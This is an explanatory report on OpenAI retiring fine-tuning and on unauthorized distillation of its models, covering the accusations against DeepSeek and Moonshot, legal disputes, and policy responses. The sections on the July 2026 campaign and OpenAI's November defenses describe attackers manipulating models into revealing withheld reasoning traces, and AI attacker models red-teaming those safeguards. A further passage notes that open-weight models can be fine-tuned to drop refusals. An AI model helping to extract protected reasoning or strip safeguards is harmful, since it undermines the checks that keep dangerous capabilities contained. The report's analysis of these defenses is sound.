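*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the end of fine-tuning to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added that prompt-based approaches "are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

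A prompt-based approach puts the guidance in each request instead of in the model's weights. A developer might include 20 worked examples of 1,000 tokens each. On GPT-4o in October 2024, those 20,000 tokens would have added 2.5 cents to every request even with the caching discount, about six times the cost of the request without them. On GPT-6 Luna they add 0.02 cents, plus a small charge for storing them in the cache. With the examples included, the request from the earlier calculation costs about 0.038 cents before any reasoning, compared with 0.048 cents for the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.

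So the claim about cost is plausible today, at least for tasks that need little reasoning. It was weaker for GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI named, which cost about 21 times as much per request as a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini at the price ChangeRadar recorded in August. OpenAI also sold smaller models, and a developer who avoided two days of work could have saved money overall at low volumes. But for a business with millions of simple requests, replacing a working student model with GPT-5.5 would have been far more expensive.

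Sawers found outside support for the idea that demand had fallen. Rinat Abdullin, who founded an AI consultancy, said that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, said that most AI engineers don't want to fine-tune, while a few specialized companies are training models more than ever. These are informed opinions, but they aren't usage figures. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells software for managing and testing AI agents and benefits if businesses work on agents instead of fine-tuning.

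Until recently, OpenAI had encouraged customers to invest in fine-tuning. In August 2024 it promised to "continue to invest in expanding our model customization options". In a 2025 report for businesses, which Sawers also quotes, it compared using an ordinary GPT model to buying a suit in a store, and fine-tuning to having one tailored.

Customers objected most to losing models they had already paid for. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted once OpenAI retired its base model. Another replied that the fine-tuned version would shut down with the base model, but expected six months' notice. Someone in the same thread complained that OpenAI's new models had become much more expensive in 2026, though OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 prices that July and August. A customer in *OpenAI's self-serve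 fine-tuning availability* suspected that OpenAI was saving money and thought the decision hurt the main appeal of its services.

A fine-tuned model depends on its base model technically as well as contractually. Fine-tuning changes the weights of one particular model, and the changes are useless without the rest of that model. OpenAI doesn't give customers the weights of these models, so only OpenAI can run the fine-tuned versions. A customer can keep the training examples and use them to train a new student, but not one of OpenAI's newer models. In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a customer had already asked what would happen to fine-tuned GPT-4o models, given that OpenAI offered no fine-tuning on GPT-5. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models closing in January, but customers can't fine-tune it.

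Sawers noted in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude through cloud services, or train open-weight models themselves. But OpenAI's ban on competing models still applies to examples that an OpenAI model wrote. A shop could safely use its saved answers to train an OpenAI model, but if it uses them to train another company's model to write customer replies, it faces the same legal doubt as the law firm with its contract summaries.

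## Unauthorized distillation and OpenAI's response, 2025–2026

OpenAI has publicly complained about companies that it suspects of collecting its models' output to train rival models, on a much larger scale than the shop's few thousand answers. It made the first of these complaints in January 2025, less than four months after it released its own distillation tools.

### DeepSeek and the memo to Congress

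That month DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled some of the best American ones. *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people take a large amount of data out through OpenAI's API the previous fall. The researchers believed these people might have links to DeepSeek, and Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating.

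OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of distillation, but DatacenterDynamics noted that the company had provided no proof. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke on Fox News of "substantial evidence", according to ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content*. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) summarized his remark as referring to evidence that OpenAI had, so it wasn't independent confirmation.

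The researchers had observed a large transfer of data. Who was behind it, whether the data was used for training, and how much it helped R1 were inferences, and the evidence for them stayed private. A resemblance between R1 and ChatGPT wouldn't settle these questions, because people post many of ChatGPT's answers online, as the ShareGPT dialogues show. A model trained on web pages can learn from those answers even if its developer never opened an OpenAI account.

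OpenAI was more specific in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. In the passages that The News printed, OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, and that it knew these employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation.

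Those passages don't show how OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek's staff, or which model, if any, the outputs helped to train. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. OpenAI also claimed more broadly that the use of its models by Chinese AI companies and university labs would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). That claim is about how useful the outputs would be, and is weaker than evidence that someone trained a model on them.

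In *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, described the memo in stronger terms, as an allegation of stolen intellectual property. But customers own the output under OpenAI's contracts, so breach of contract is a more natural description than theft.

Even if OpenAI had proved that DeepSeek collected the data, the effect on DeepSeek's models would be hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, explains why in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A clean test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests of science and coding. This may be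 because those skills are easier to distill, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into the most useful skills.

CNAS nevertheless considers the threat significant, partly because it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such capable companies to invest so much in something that wasn't worthwhile. Their investment is reasonable evidence that they expect to benefit, but little evidence of how much they do. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* adds that a developer may use another company's model in only one part of a long process, and that the other stages make it hard to tell how much the model contributed.

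The US government largely shared OpenAI's concern. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify, punish and deter unauthorized distillation by foreign companies, and the White House accused entities "principally based in China" in a memorandum of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about such campaigns, as described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

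### The campaign of July 2026

OpenAI made its next detailed accusation on 30 September 2026, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said it had stopped a coordinated attempt to extract its models' reasoning traces, which it had withheld from users since o1-preview. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated the models into revealing the traces, but did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to users' stored conversations.

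OpenAI first saw a low level of activity from the distillation campaign on 1 July, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). On 24 and 25 July it recorded 16,000 requests from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

These numbers show wide participation but not how much the operators obtained. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, points out that the 16,000 requests were attempts, not successes. CNAS cites an estimate for another campaign that works out to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per request. At that rate, 16,000 successful requests would yield 160 to 400 million tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, so two days of requests would have supplied at most about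 6% of a dataset that size. The whole campaign may have collected more, and exact reasoning traces are probably more valuable per token than ordinary text.

OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation, its term for the systematic, unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. This wording is appropriately cautious because OpenAI could see requests on its own platform but not what anyone did with the answers.

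OpenAI was less cautious about who was responsible. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson found no technical evidence for this attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Outside researchers had reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, which is good evidence that the weakness was real but doesn't show whether Moonshot was involved.

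Press accounts blurred the distinction between Moonshot and the individuals associated with it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) presented the accusation as one against the company itself. That may turn out to be right, but people associated with a company can act without its orders.

### What OpenAI changed in November

OpenAI banned the offending accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and fixed the weakness. On 20 November it published a broader description of its defenses, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning traces and uses separate classifiers to check the requests and the output. Investigators also look for groups of accounts that work together. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI takes action against thousands to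 tens of thousands of accounts a week. This enforcement figure doesn't show how many of those accounts were distilling.

To test the defenses, OpenAI had six AI models act as attackers. The models could adjust their approach based on the responses, but had only the information available to an outside user. On GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards it had at its release in September, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time on average. On GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, the rate was 0.2%. The success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

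At the success rates for earlier requests, 16,000 real attempts would produce about 8,600 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large drop, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the two models differ in more than their safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more than a month after stopping the July campaign, yet the model still revealed its reasoning in more than half of these tests. OpenAI has since begun adding some of the newer defenses to it.

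OpenAI's defenses also affect ordinary developers. If their software shortens or edits the earlier part of a conversation, the newest models may discard the reasoning that followed and work it out again, which takes more time and money and can make the answers worse. OpenAI recommends leaving the history unchanged or using its own tool to compress it. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often its defenses block legitimate requests. Its competitor Anthropic has published a rate of less than 0.1% for similar defenses.

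### How much the exact traces are worth

This effort makes sense only if a student model learns more from exact reasoning traces than from the summaries OpenAI already shows users. OpenAI tested this by having an Astra-class teacher model work through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It trained two copies of the same model as students, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the exact traces. Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct solutions.

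The table shows the models' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks when they could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software.

| Benchmark and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
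| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Exact traces helped at both stages. But after reinforcement learning, when the students could reason for only about 16,000 tokens, the one trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% compared with 13.6% for the one trained on exact traces. This may be because a student that has learned to reason at length does badly when it has to stop early, but OpenAI's scores don't establish the cause.

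OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces limits how much capability others can copy. The table supports this, but it also shows that after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on both benchmarks than the student trained on traces had before it. A company that does this extra training could therefore recover much of the capability it loses without the traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, go further and conclude that a defense probably fails if it leaks enough to reconstruct even approximate traces. OpenAI's students still differed by 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning, so the exact traces kept some value in its experiment. OpenAI used only one student model and one training procedure, and says it will try others.

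OpenAI also adopted new usage policies, which took effect on 20 November and forbid customers to use its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. This covers more than distillation in the strict sense, because a model that only grades a student model's answers may never give the student any text to copy. The policies also explicitly ban attempts to extract protected reasoning, and they apply to people who do this work for someone else. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its approval.

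The new wording may matter to the law firm that summarizes contracts. Whether or not its in-house model competes with OpenAI, the firm would have trouble denying that the model replaces OpenAI's, since that is the reason for building it.

### Two kinds of student

The online shop and a company that distills without permission may use the same training method. They end up with very different rights over the result:

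| | Licensed, with OpenAI's tools | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and hosts the student | OpenAI keeps the weights and runs the model for the customer | The developer, or anyone who downloads the weights if they are open |
| What the student may learn from | The teacher's answers, but not its reasoning traces | Nothing, under OpenAI's terms; in practice, answers and any traces the developer can extract |
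| Who is paid | OpenAI, for the teacher's answers, the training and every later request | OpenAI, at most for the teacher's answers; the student's host for later requests |
| Who applies safety checks | OpenAI and the customer | The developer, if anyone |
| Who can switch the student off | OpenAI | The developer, but nobody once others have copies |

OpenAI is now ending fine-tuning and retiring the models its customers trained, but it cannot retire a Kimi or DeepSeek model that someone has downloaded.

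### Safety and commercial interest

OpenAI presents unauthorized distillation mainly as a safety problem, arguing that a student model can copy a dangerous skill without the safeguards that came with it. This is plausible given how fine-tuning works. A developer who collects successful solutions to coding problems has no reason to include examples of the teacher refusing to write malware. The classifiers that screen requests are also separate from the teacher, so a student can't learn them from the teacher's answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies that includes OpenAI, makes much the same argument in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

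The commercial interest is equally clear. CNAS, which wants stronger action against distillation, says that American developers' business strategies depend on having better models than their competitors, and that they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from its API fees. Most of OpenAI's defenses serve both purposes, so they aren't evidence of which matters more to the company.

Safety and commercial interests can call for different rules for a harmless competitor. A rule written only for safety could allow an American start-up to distill a general assistant from an OpenAI model if it added strong safeguards and removed any hacking skill. OpenAI's contract forbids this, because the exceptions to its ban depend on what the student model is for and who provides it, not on how dangerous it is. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as something done for a foreign adversary, which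 would exclude the start-up, but OpenAI's definition has no such limit.

OpenAI's own open-weight models also complicate the safety argument for its ban on training competing models. In August 2025 it released two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't prohibit this. Anyone can download the models, read their full reasoning traces and train a rival to ChatGPT on their outputs. Users can also fine-tune them to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI can reply that the risk depends on what a model can do, and that these models are much weaker than Astra. That is a good answer, but it supports a rule about dangerous capabilities, and the ban in OpenAI's API contract is much broader. The safety argument is most convincing for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and much less convincing for an assistant that writes emails.

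### Objections to the ban

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September 2026. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. OpenAI agrees that the technique is common, and sold tools for it. It objects to distillation without permission, so the technique's neutrality is no defense for a company that got around access restrictions. The ministry's point about facts is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI has published numbers and dates but hardly anything that would let an outsider check who was behind the accounts.

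Critics in the United States called OpenAI a hypocrite because it had trained its own models on other people's writing without permission or payment, as 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* pointed out in January 2025. OpenAI can answer that its customers accept a contract, while most people whose work it collected had no contract with it. That difference matters legally, but it does little to answer the moral criticism, because those writers never had the chance to set terms. The criticism weakens OpenAI's claim to be a victim, though it doesn't give DeepSeek a right to break an agreement.

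It's also uncertain whether a court would enforce the ban. In a 2024 article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Mark Lemley of Stanford and Peter Henderson of Princeton argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's outputs, so a company may have nothing to license. The company could sue for breach of contract instead, but US courts sometimes hold that federal copyright law overrides a contract that tries to create similar protection. Lemley and Henderson expect bans on competition to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. When they wrote, no AI company had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, despite frequent violations.

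A contract also binds only those who accept it. If a Chinese developer buys a million saved answers from an intermediary, OpenAI may have a claim against the intermediary but not against the developer. Even if OpenAI won a case against a company in China, it might struggle to collect damages.

So far, OpenAI has relied mainly on technical defenses and account bans, which it can impose without going to court. These measures work only on its own platform and can't remove what a student model has already learned. In November, OpenAI also backed legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models. Sanctions could apply even to a company that has no contract with OpenAI.
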